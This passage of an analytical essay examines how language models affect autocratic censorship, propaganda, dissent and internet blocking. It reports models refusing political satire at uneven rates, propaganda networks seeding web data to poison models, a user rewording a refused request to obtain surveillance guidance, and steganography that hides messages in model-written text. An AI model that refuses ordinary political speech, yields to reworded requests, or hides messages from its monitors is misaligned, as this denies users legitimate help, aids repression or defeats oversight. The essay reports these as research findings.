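American models also refuse to criticise some rulers more than others. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. They refused 14 percent of those about the United States, Britain, Japan,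 Taiwan and Chile.

The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Some responses cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump. Other responses cited Thailand's law against insulting the king.

Models differ widely in which political requests they refuse. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no flyers or limericks about anyone. A user who can choose between models can therefore avoid these refusals.

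Two of the ten models came from DeepSeek, which may have raised the average refusal rate for China, but Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in American models alone. Four American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Training data or rules meant to keep users safe could produce this result without any government asking for it. Model responses that advised against protesting in a restrictive country often cited the danger to the user rather than praising the government. That may be good advice for someone in Riyadh, but it also means that a regime's threats can discourage people through a foreign chatbot the regime doesn't control.

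### Seeding the web on purpose

If propaganda affects chatbots by accident, a government could also publish it to influence them deliberately. Roberts told Truex that this was already happening, and gave the example of Russia putting many websites online so that AI developers would collect them. Her example fits the Pravda network, whose material DFRLab found in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

Generating the articles would cost very little. At the prices Williams and colleagues found, a language model could write 3.1 million articles, the number of matches in CulturaX, for between $3,100 and $93,000. In Llama 2's case, 6,400 articles were enough to shift the model's output.

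Getting the articles into a commercial model is harder. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality sites from their data, and a network of copied articles on unknown websites is an obvious target. Waight and colleagues also added their articles after the model's main training, when new text has more influence than it would if mixed in from the start. They expect the strongest effects in languages that have little other text and belong mostly to one country. English has plenty of text from many countries, so a network that wants to reach Americans should do better with an obscure claim that no one else has written about than with a well-known one.

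DFRLab's finding is good evidence that the material reached users, but it may not have reached them through training. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and can quote an article published that morning. A company can quickly exclude the site from its chatbot's searches, but propaganda the model has learned is much harder to remove.

Intent is uncertain too, because a network of this kind may also be meant to attract human readers or improve search rankings. In the Good Authority article, Roberts and her co-authors write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect that governments will. The evidence for deliberate seeding is therefore weaker than the evidence for accidental influence. Russian material does appear in some answers, but none of this evidence shows that seeding has changed a major model's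 answers about a well-known subject.

### What control costs the regime

Compliance is cheap if the main expense is checking answers. If a reviewer spends one minute on each answer to 70,000 test questions, the work takes about 146 eight-hour shifts and costs less than $4,400 at the $30 a shift assumed earlier for censors. If all 611 registered services did this separately, the total would be about $2.7 million, compared with at least $250 million a year for China's human censors of social media posts. Each new version of a model needs another test, and these figures exclude the cost of lawyers, engineers and delayed launches. Even so, checking a model's answers in advance takes far less labour than reading everything people write.

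Censorship also makes chatbots less useful, but apparently not by much. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found in 2024 that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. Roberts and Pan both told Truex that Chinese models perform very well on most tasks.

The mistakes can still be irritating. DeepSeek was helping Pan plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when it came to a section connected to Mao Zedong. The app deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices and opening times. She says nobody knows how common this is. Ablove and colleagues put the number of chatbot users in China at more than 600 million. If each had one harmless conversation a day and the filters deleted one in 10,000, they would delete 60,000 a day. But each user would lose one only about every 27 years, which is unlikely to cause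 a broad backlash.

People who know little about politics lose the most from incomplete answers. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, while others want to learn and may not realise the answer is incomplete. This suits a spin dictator, who mainly needs to keep the less informed part of the public from learning more.

Liu and colleagues argue that the regime loses information as well. Censors who leave some complaints online help the central government learn about corrupt officials, but a chatbot that refuses to help write a complaint prevents it from ever appearing. The loss is smaller than this suggests, because the company still receives the user's request. All five services that Ablove and colleagues studied collected usage data. If officials can see the requests, they might even learn of grievances that people would never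 post in public, though users would have good reason to stop asking once this became known.

Once a company has released the files of an open-weight model, neither the company nor the state can control what people do with them. Pan considers this a real source of power for users, who can train the model further or disable the parts that produce refusals. The files also don't include the app's filters. One of the models in Pan's study with Xu was an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, and according to Point of View, a team of European scientists has removed the censorship from a Chinese model.

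Altering a model doesn't restore information that the developer removed before training, although a user can give the model documents to read. Altering a model and running it on one's own computer is also harder than installing a VPN, which few people in China bothered to do. But one skilled person can alter a model and share it, so the number of people able to alter one matters less than the number able to find and run a copy.

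Open release also has advantages for the regime. Companies abroad build products on Chinese models, and any restrictions built into those models remain unless someone removes them. China's government gives up some control at home but may gain influence over users it could not otherwise reach.

### Are private conversations harder to censor?

Some writers think all these controls will fail. Cameron Berg, who directs an AI research nonprofit, argued this in a Wall Street Journal essay, "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". Point of View summarises one of his arguments, that a model trained on human reasoning also learns the habits of honest inquiry and logical consistency. On this view, a developer can teach the model to avoid discussing Tiananmen, but can't remove its ability to reason without making it useless. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China*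 endorses the essay and argues that China's wish for world-class AI conflicts with its wish to control what people can ask.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) argues that the Great Firewall worked because censors could block websites, filter searches and monitor social media, but a chatbot can spread subversive ideas in private conversations. On this view, American models without Chinese restrictions would be an even greater threat if people in China could use them.

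Both arguments have some merit. The erratic filters show that developers can't predict all of a model's output, and a user can approach a forbidden subject through questions that seem harmless. Woo reports that Beijing worries chatbots could lead people to question Party rule.

A conversation with a chatbot is private from other citizens but not from the company that runs it. The company's computers process every word, and its filters can stop an answer halfway through. Many Chinese services also require a phone number linked to the user's identity card. The company therefore has more control over the conversation than it would over one between two friends. China also blocks American models, so Chinese users can learn from them only by getting round the block.

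A more capable model may also be better at avoiding politically risky answers, because a model that can reason about politics can work out what its developer wants it to leave out. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models can distinguish criticism from organising when asked. It is unclear whether developers will use that ability to refuse less or to evade questions more smoothly.

Chatbot conversations are private, which also limits how much damage a forbidden answer can do. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a banking scandal and it gives one in 100 of them a forbidden answer. Those 10,000 people learn the truth, but each doesn't know that the others have. If they had read and commented on a post with the same information, they would also have seen that others were angry, which people need to know before they risk a protest. A regime can therefore tolerate more mistakes by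 its chatbots than by its social media censors, as long as it can stop people from sharing the answers.

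## What do a regime's opponents gain from cheap language?

People who learn something damaging about the regime from a chatbot threaten it only if they tell others. Spreading such information is the work of the regime's challengers, who include dissidents, opposition parties and independent media. Challengers can use many of the same language models as the regime, at the same prices, but an equal fall in costs doesn't necessarily help the weaker side.

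### Ten times as many posts on both sides

Suppose a regime publishes 100,000 posts about a dispute and its critics publish 1,000. If a language model lets both sides write ten times as much, the critics' share stays at about 1 percent. Their share changes only if something other than writing was limiting how much one side published, as in the last two rows of this table of invented numbers.

| Situation | Regime's posts | Critics' posts | Critics' share |
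|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both sides write ten times as much | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| The regime lacks accounts and can only double its output | 200,000 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| Critics fear arrest and only double their output | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The third row resembles conditions on foreign platforms, which remove many of a regime's fake accounts and where exiles can post under their own names. The fourth is closer to conditions at home, where the regime controls the platforms and the police. Cheap text alone should therefore help critics more abroad than at home.

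In Guriev and Treisman's model, a single critical message that gets past the censors can bring down an incompetent ruler. If each message has an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent for 1,000 messages, and at least one of 10,000 will almost certainly get through. But 10,000 rewordings of one accusation are not independent attempts, because a censor who recognises the subject will catch most of them. Critics gain more when a language model does work that they could not safely do themselves or afford to pay a person to do.

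### Newsreaders the police can't arrest

Venezuela's independent media needed people who could safely appear on camera. After the July 2024 presidential election, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing the tally sheets, and the authorities detained more than 2,000 people in the protests that followed, according to El Venezolano News. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2024) described reporters who stayed off camera, left their names off stories and avoided opposition rallies.

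More than a dozen outlets responded with Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"), a video newscast organised by the Colombia-based group Connectas. Its presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"), were AI-generated to protect reporters, as Connectas's director, Carlos Huertas, explained in Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024). Rueda (2024) reported for American public radio that journalists wrote the scripts and about 20 news sites posted the four-minute programme.

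The AI avatars replaced the only staff member viewers could have identified. The outlets could already publish text without bylines, so they gained only a safer way to make video. The avatars did not protect reporters gathering the news. One journalist told CPJ that security agents were tracking individual reporters' articles and posts, and had filmed her at opposition rallies.

Operación Retuit won a King of Spain journalism prize in 2025, but that doesn't show that the programme reached many Venezuelans or kept anyone out of jail. Censorship and arrests of journalists increased after the election, according to Reuters Institute's *These are the exiled Venezuelan journalists joining forces*, and internet providers often block independent news sites at the government's request. Government-sponsored campaigns had also already used AI anchors to spread false news a year earlier, according to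 Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024), by one of the participating outlets.

### Speeches from a prison cell

In late 2023, Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, had plenty of followers, but he was in jail and his party, the PTI, could not hold public rallies. That December, the party held a rally online and played a speech in a synthetic version of Khan's voice. Khan had sent out a shorthand script, lawyers had expanded it, and the party had run the result through a voice-cloning program, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail*. A caption identified the voice as AI-generated. A party official told Dawn that the synthetic voice was a 60 to 65 percent match for Khan's and that the speech began and ended with his real voice.

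Imran Khan's AI-crafted speech drew more than 1.4 million views on YouTube despite internet disruptions, according to Reuters' *Pakistan's jailed Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to lure votes*. His party won the most seats in the February 2024 election, and he gave an AI-generated victory speech. His two main rivals then announced plans for a coalition that would keep the party out of government, according to Fortune (2024).

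This result doesn't show how many votes the speeches won. Khan was already popular, and a supporter could have read his notes aloud instead. The large audience fits the evidence from Russian and Chinese operations that having an established following matters more than using AI. Pakistan's opposition could still win seats, so the case is a poor guide to more closed regimes.

Khan's team used software from ElevenLabs, an American company that could have withdrawn the service. Dissidents can avoid this risk by using an open-weight model, but someone has to set it up and run it, and in an autocracy the police may find it on that person's computer.

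### Translation helps both sides

Translation lets a small exile group address foreign journalists, courts and governments. Translating ten articles a day into four languages would cost between 4 cents and $1.20 a day if each of the 40 translations cost as much as Williams and colleagues found for generating an article. But cheap translation may help the police back home more, because many exiles already speak the language of the country they live in, while the police often can't read what exiles write there.

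*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) examines cases in which state-linked users had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, help them monitor people, including dissidents abroad. The cases come from a report Anthropic published in September 2026. Such repression used to require linguists, trained analysts and software engineers, and Pundyk and colleagues think the cases show that AI can replace some of them. One system automatically reviewed at least 15 to 30 foreign news reports a day. Others could turn scattered public posts into reports on a person's relationships, political leanings and whereabouts. The site anoni.net summarises both publications in *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026).

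One group planned to file mass complaints against journalists at exiled media, which could get their accounts removed, but Anthropic found no sign that the group had carried out the plan. Claude refused some requests, but in another case a user reworded a refused request and obtained guidance that named ten civilians. Anthropic banned the users' accounts but could not switch off a surveillance system that ran entirely on the operator's own machines. The report covers only what one company detected, and it does not show that the monitoring led to physical attacks. It is still evidence that wider reach makes exiles easier to watch.

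### Work that organisations used to do

In Truex's interview, Roberts suggested that AI might replace some of the work that independent organisations did in China, where the government has largely crushed civil society over the past 15 to 20 years. Without meeting in person, a few people could use AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own) to search millions of government documents for corruption or for evidence to use in a case against a local government.

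A model could process a million pages of 500 tokens each for $45 at $0.09 per million tokens, one of the prices quoted earlier for an open-weight model. A person reading a page a minute would need about eight years of full-time work. But activists have the same problem with false positives as censors. Suppose 100 of the pages contain evidence of corruption, and the model finds 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. Someone then has to check about 10,000 pages, which takes five months of full-time work at five minutes a page. That is still far less than eight years, but skipping the check would be dangerous because a false accusation gives an official grounds to sue or prosecute.

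This gain is the most promising of the four because small groups are short of staff. A smaller team also gives the police fewer chances to plant an informer, much as automation spares a dictator from relying on disloyal employees. However, organisations also find lawyers, win the trust of witnesses and support members who are arrested. The documents also have to be available. Roberts's example of a case against a local government is well chosen, since Beijing has its own reasons to want evidence of local corruption. Evidence against the national leadership would be harder to find, and no court would hear the case. Users in China would also need a model that accepts political requests, which the main Chinese models often refuse.

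Some writers think activists are already benefiting. *Journal of Democracy*'s "How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders" argues that activists are learning to use agents to compete on more equal terms. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) concludes that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption. To test such claims, researchers would have to compare court cases won, officials dismissed or abuses stopped with and without AI. They do not seem to have done so yet, so the case for AI as a substitute for civil society rests on what the tools can do.

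### The liar's dividend

Evidence of an abuse is useful only if people believe it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers get when the existence of convincing fakes makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference in which a denial becomes more credible as people come to think fabrication is more common.

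Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that the police shot protesters. If the police did, footage would come out half the time. If they didn't, fake footage would appear 5 percent of the time. Someone who sees a video should be 91 percent sure that the shooting happened. If fake footage would instead appear half the time, that person should stay at 50 percent.

A regime can also increase the dividend by suppressing real footage. If an internet shutdown leaves only a 10 percent chance that footage of a real shooting gets out, and people abroad keep producing fakes at the same rate, a video makes the viewer only 67 percent sure.

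*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the largest experimental test. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers showed 15,287 American adults stories about real scandals in which four former politicians had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

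When participants had read about the scandal, both versions of the false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no response. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When participants had watched a video of the remarks, three of four tests found no clear benefit. The exception was a version that blamed opponents, tested just after the 2022 elections. Falsely claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising, but not clearly better than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Politicians may therefore have been getting much of this benefit long before AI.

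A newer experiment found that people can also come to doubt video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, real footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Those who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video. But an apology confirms the offence, and no group read a plain denial or no response, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the deepfake claim helping the politician and how much from the apology hurting him or her.

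Both studies tested minor scandals in democracies, on people with little at stake. A case from Sudan suggests that the tactic can fail badly. In 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4 percent distrusted it, while 1.9 percent believed it. Many commenters thought that AI could not yet imitate the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others cited Ardol's reputation. Popular comments are not a representative sample of public opinion. AI has also become much better at such details since then, so the first objection would be weaker today.

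### Who collects the dividend?

During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained anyone carrying protest footage, according to Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026). When a widely shared picture of bodies in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated, the regime's supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same place, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026). Journalists had authenticated other footage from the morgue, including three videos in Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026).

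Critics had helped create this problem. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, found seven AI-generated videos of the protests, from both pro- and anti-government accounts, with about 3.5 million views (Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*). Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent* describes similar fakes on TikTok in 2025 that showed mass protests in China after an actor's suspicious death. Such fakes attract views for the people who post them but make everyone else's genuine footage less credible.

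The regime's opponents can also dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing around 170 people according to the Iranian authorities. After Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of newly dug graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed it was real. A regime that spreads distrust may not be believed when it tells the truth. Alimardani and Rigot write that many Iranians had doubted official reports of civilian deaths in the June 2025 war because the state had lied to them for decades.

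The evidence still suggests that incumbents gain more. They commit most of the abuses that other people film, so they have more to deny. They can broadcast the denial, jail the witnesses and block the journalists who would disprove it. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check wiped out the politician's gain, but a censored public may never see one. A denial doesn't have to convince anyone if it causes enough delay. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about international criminal trials, where a commander could claim that someone had cloned the voice giving an unlawful order.

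It is less clear how often rulers use the tactic. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) write that politicians had called authentic material AI-generated in a third of the cases sent to a deepfake response team at the human rights group WITNESS in 2024. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) also gives a figure of about a third, but attributes the false claims to both politicians and confused members of the public. Since people send the team only material they already doubt, neither figure applies to footage in general.

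Cameras that digitally sign their recordings could reduce the dividend, because a signature can show where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. But once most genuine recordings are signed, people will trust unsigned recordings less. That would hurt witnesses who leave out identifying data for their own safety. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses control what identifying data their evidence contains.

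### The lesson of social media

Observers had similar hopes for social media around 2011, when protesters used it during the Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings against Arab autocrats. Pan recalls that people called it "liberation technology" because anyone could now publish. She says it helped people coordinate but did not bring the democratisation many expected. Roberts says people sometimes used it to organise and governments sometimes used it to repress, and the outcome depended on who used it better.

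The research on Weibo also found mixed effects, linking the site both to more protests and to closer monitoring of officials. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising even as digital surveillance has expanded. They attribute this partly to grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land, which people can discuss in person when censors delete their posts.

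A regime's opponents have reason to expect less from language models than people expected from social media. Social media gave critics two things they had lacked, an audience and a way to see how many others shared their anger. A language model gives them labour, which is valuable to a newsroom whose presenters are in danger or to a lawyer with a million pages to read, but doesn't replace an audience or the knowledge that others are angry too.

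## Do language models help people get past internet blocks?

Exiled journalists and foreign platforms can reach people at home only through networks that the state controls. When someone opens a website, the request passes through an internet provider's equipment, and the state can make the provider drop it. Circumvention tools such as VPNs try to get the request through anyway. Both blocking and circumvention deal mostly with packets of data rather than written language, so language models are of little use for either.

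### Addresses, names and patterns

The simplest way to block a website is to drop all packets sent to its server's numeric address. The state can also block by name. Before a phone connects to a site, it looks up the site's address in an online directory, and the internet provider can return a false answer. The site's name also usually appears unencrypted at the start of the connection, where filtering equipment can read it.

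A VPN defeats both methods by encrypting the traffic and sending it through a server abroad. The provider then sees only a connection to that server. The state can respond by finding and blocking the server's address, or by learning to recognise VPN traffic from patterns such as packet size and timing.

| Blocking method | What the equipment checks | How circumvention tools respond | Drawback for the state |
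|---|---|---|---|
| By address | The server's numeric address | Move to a new server | Blocks other sites at the same address |
| By name | The site's name in the lookup or at the start of the connection | Encrypt the lookup or use a VPN | Easy to get round |
| By traffic pattern | Packet size, timing and format | Disguise the traffic | Cuts off harmless traffic that looks similar |

Disguising traffic is difficult. Obfs4, a disguise used with the anonymity network Tor, scrambles packets so that they match no known format. But ordinary encrypted traffic does follow known formats, so the randomness stands out. In laboratory tests reported in *One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (Ling, Gan and Qian, 2026), even a simple classifier recognised nearly every obfs4 connection at its normal sensitivity.

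Internet blocking and the tools for evading it don't involve prose. The data passing through the blocking equipment is encrypted, and a language model can't read it any better than older software can. AI can still affect how well blocking works in a few ways, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

### Machine learning in the filters

The best field evidence is about the state's efforts to filter traffic. Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, spent 2.27 billion rubles (about $28 million at 80 rubles to the dollar) to build a machine-learning system that filters traffic, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). The system runs a Russian-made model on the regulator's own machines.

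The new system adds to filtering equipment that Russian providers already have on their networks. Experts think it could detect VPNs from packet sizes, the timing and length of connections, and server details, according to Псковская Лента Новостей's *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей*. The regulator has not revealed how the system works, but nothing suggests that it depends on a language model. There is also no public evidence of how well it works.

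False positives are a smaller problem for a VPN filter than for one that screens posts, because VPNs are much more common than forbidden posts. Suppose a country makes a billion connections a day, 5 percent of them through VPNs. A filter that catches 90 percent of the VPN connections and wrongly cuts 0.1 percent of the others blocks 45 million VPN connections and 950,000 others, so about 98 percent of its blocks are correct. The wrong blocks may still interrupt payments and business calls. Companies also use VPNs to connect their own offices, so even correct blocks can hurt the economy.

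Ling and colleagues built FlowPaint, a program that uses AI to disguise internet traffic to help it get past blocks. It turns the headers of packets, which carry delivery information, into a picture. A diffusion model, a kind of AI that generates images, then follows an instruction in ordinary language to make the picture resemble harmless traffic. FlowPaint turns the altered picture back into packets and leaves the encrypted contents unchanged.

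Ling and colleagues tested FlowPaint on four classifiers set to flag no more than 0.1 percent of harmless traffic. One classifier missed all the disguised traffic, but another caught between 94 and 99 percent of it, and a state would presumably choose the one that works. They argue that under realistic conditions the better classifier would also block about a quarter of harmless traffic. But a quarter of the harmless test traffic used a format that they had deliberately left out of the classifier's training. The false alarms probably came from that format, which a state could add to the training data.

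They also used mock censors instead of a real national firewall. Geneva, an older program that finds gaps in a firewall by trial and error, without a language model, has been more useful in practice. Ling and colleagues report that one of its strategies got through China's Great Firewall 98 percent of the time.

### Help for programmers and users

Language models can write code, so they should help the small teams that maintain circumvention tools. Suppose a state changes its filters every two weeks and a team needs a week to repair its tool each time. The tool works half the time. If AI cuts the repair to a day, the tool works 93 percent of the time. But the state's programmers can use AI too. If they start changing the filters every two days, the tool works only half the time again.

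A chatbot could also guide users through installing a tool, which matters more when the tool is no longer available from the usual sources. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) reports that VPNs in Russia are increasingly being blocked and removed from app stores. This guidance could help people who find VPNs too much trouble, as some did in the Chinese surveys Roberts described, but not those who see no reason to use one. In China, the people who most need this help would have to get it from a chatbot that the state supervises.

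Both benefits are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either one in the field.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Cheap text generation is most directly useful for linguistic steganography, which conceals the existence of a secret message by hiding it inside an innocent one. Encryption conceals only the content, so the state can still see that someone sent an encrypted message and block it.

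A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities, normally at random. Steganography hides a secret message in the text by using the message's bits to make these choices instead. For example, if four words are equally likely, they can stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each choice carries two bits. A receiver with the same model, starting text and secret key can reconstruct the lists and read the bits back.

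The program first encrypts the message so that its bits look random. This allows the best methods to hide it in text with exactly the same statistical properties as the language model's normal output. A censor who scanned the text with another language model would find only a restaurant review. Such a review also becomes less suspicious as more people post AI-written text.

Steganography can't carry much data, however. At two bits a word, a 20-word message compressed to about 240 bits would fit in a 120-word review, but a one-megabyte photograph would need four million words. The method can therefore send a meeting place, but it can't replace a VPN for browsing or watching videos. The sender and receiver also have to agree on a key beforehand, so it is no use for informing the public.

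Hiding messages in text written by language models is still laboratory work. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, reviewed 148 ways of hiding messages and 60 ways of detecting them, and concluded that the field still lacks ready-to-use software. One problem is that two computers can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same model, which garbles the message. Another is that a platform might reword posts to destroy anything hidden in them. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) offers methods that survive paraphrasing.

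### Models that work without a connection

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it when the internet is off. During a shutdown, the model could translate a document or explain how to treat a wound. Long shutdowns have left people unable to get life-saving medical information, Freedom House researcher Kian Vesteinsson says in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026).

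But people can't use a downloaded model to find out what happened that morning or whether their relatives are safe. Some downloaded models also have built-in political restrictions. *R1dacted* (2025) examines those in DeepSeek's R1. There is no good field evidence on how many people have used such models during a shutdown, or whether the models helped them.

### Most people don't try

Even a free tool that always works is useless to people who don't want the blocked content. Heo and Zerbini (2026) cite evidence in *Segment and Rule* that at least 5 to 10 percent of internet users in China have bypassed the firewall at some point, mostly for entertainment and other non-news content.

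For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those with free access never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also gave some students temporary incentives to read foreign news, including small rewards for answering questions about it. These students kept reading it after the rewards stopped, and they became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Their demand had been low partly because they didn't know what foreign news offered. The students told others little of what they learned, so giving many more people free access might not have weakened censorship much.

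This suggests that cheaper circumvention tools alone will change little in normal times. The participants were young, educated and living in the capital, so demand among the wider public is probably even lower.

A crisis can raise demand for circumvention without any rewards. Keng-Chi Chang, William Hobbs, Margaret Roberts and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld studied the COVID-19 outbreak in a chapter of *Essays in Computational Studies of Political Behavior on Social Media* (Chang, 2024). They tracked app downloads, Twitter use in China, the accounts Chinese users began to follow, and views of Chinese-language Wikipedia. Circumvention increased throughout China after the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020.

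People who got past the firewall read about more than the virus. Between 24 January and 13 March, Wikipedia pages on politically sensitive subjects and current and past leaders gained views faster than Chinese-language Wikipedia as a whole. Those figures include readers in Taiwan and elsewhere, so the Twitter data are better evidence about China. The researchers compared the growth in Twitter followers from China with that from Hong Kong, where people could use Twitter freely, to separate the effect of getting past the firewall from general interest in the pandemic. New users in China stayed on Twitter at about the same rate as new users elsewhere.

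The crisis had a similar effect to Chen and Yang's rewards, but nationwide and at a time when the government had more to hide.

### A firewall low enough to climb

Heo and Zerbini show mathematically that a regime can do better with a firewall that determined people can get past than with complete censorship.

In the introductory example, the government is equally likely to be performing well or badly. Each citizen has a score between 0 and 1 and obeys only if they believe the chance that the government is performing well is at least that high. Citizens who know nothing put the chance at 50 percent, so supporters (those with scores up to 0.5) obey and opponents don't. Anyone who gets past the firewall learns the truth and obeys only if the government is performing well.

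The regime decides how hard it is to get past the firewall. If nobody can get past it, only supporters obey. If everyone can, everyone obeys when the news is good and almost nobody does when it is bad. The regime does best when only opponents get past. Supporters then obey because they hear no bad news, and opponents, who would never obey if they were blocked, obey half the time.

The regime doesn't need to know who its opponents are, because people decide for themselves whether access is worth the cost of getting past the block. Information is worth most to the undecided, since it is most likely to change what they do. Heo and Zerbini assume that opponents also enjoy foreign films, sport and social media more than supporters do. In their example, access is worth at most 0.505 to a supporter and between 0.505 and 0.51 to an opponent, so at a cost of 0.505 opponents get past the block and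 supporters don't.

The table assumes that citizens' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rows for costs of 0.40 and 0.20 extend the paper's example with the same formulas.

| Cost of getting past the firewall | Who gets past it | Average share who obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 or more | Nobody | 50% |
| 0.505 | Opponents | 75% |
| 0.40 | Opponents and the least committed supporters | 70% |
| 0.20 | Everyone except firm supporters | 60% |
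| 0 | Everyone | 50% |

Easier circumvention can therefore help or hurt the regime. If the firewall was keeping everyone in, making it slightly easier to get past lets opponents out and raises obedience from 50 to 75 percent. If the difficulty was already ideal for the regime, making it any easier lets supporters out too, and obedience drops. The regime can prevent that drop by strengthening the firewall, unless it lacks the technology or its economy couldn't bear the stronger controls.

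A crisis can have the same effect as lowering the cost of getting past the firewall. If it makes access worth 0.2 more to everyone, a cost of 0.505 stops only the people whom 0.305 would have stopped before, and obedience falls from 75 to 65 percent. To prevent this, the regime has to raise the cost as soon as the crisis begins.

Russia may soon put a direct price on getting past internet blocks. Its digital ministry wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for people who use VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). Nothing in the plan suggests that the government wants its opponents to keep paying for that access.

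The theory depends on some strong assumptions. Opponents have to value access more than undecided people do, or the regime does best to keep everyone in. The foreign press also has to publish news that reflects well on the regime fairly often, though bad news about other countries can count. In the example, the ideal cost is only about 1 percent away from one that keeps everyone in, and no real government could reliably be that precise.

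The experimental evidence only partly fits the theory. Heo and Zerbini cite studies in China and Rwanda in which access to a VPN made supporters less favourable to the regime, as the model predicts. But the Rwandan study found no effect on opponents, and the theory depends on some of them being won over. The model also leaves out collective action. In the model, opponents read foreign news separately and decide whether to obey, but real opponents can use the same connection to organise a protest.

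### Why cut the connection?

In the example, a complete block brings obedience back down to 50 percent, so a regime interested only in persuasion would avoid one. Iran imposed two in 2026. *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, covers both prominently. The survey includes 38 countries with about 71 percent of the world's internet users. Conditions worsened in 16 of them and improved in 8.

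On 8 January, during mass protests and a violent crackdown, Iran's authorities cut off nearly all internet access. Traffic from the country fell effectively to zero, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (2026). An estimated 92 million people lost their connections, and the shutdown lasted about 20 days. Prakash (2026) notes in *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* that it was harsher than the 2019 and 2022 shutdowns because it also hit Iran's domestic network. Monitors and rights groups feared that as many as 22,000 people had died in the crackdown, according to ARTICLE 19's *Iran* (2026), but the shutdown made that figure very hard to check.

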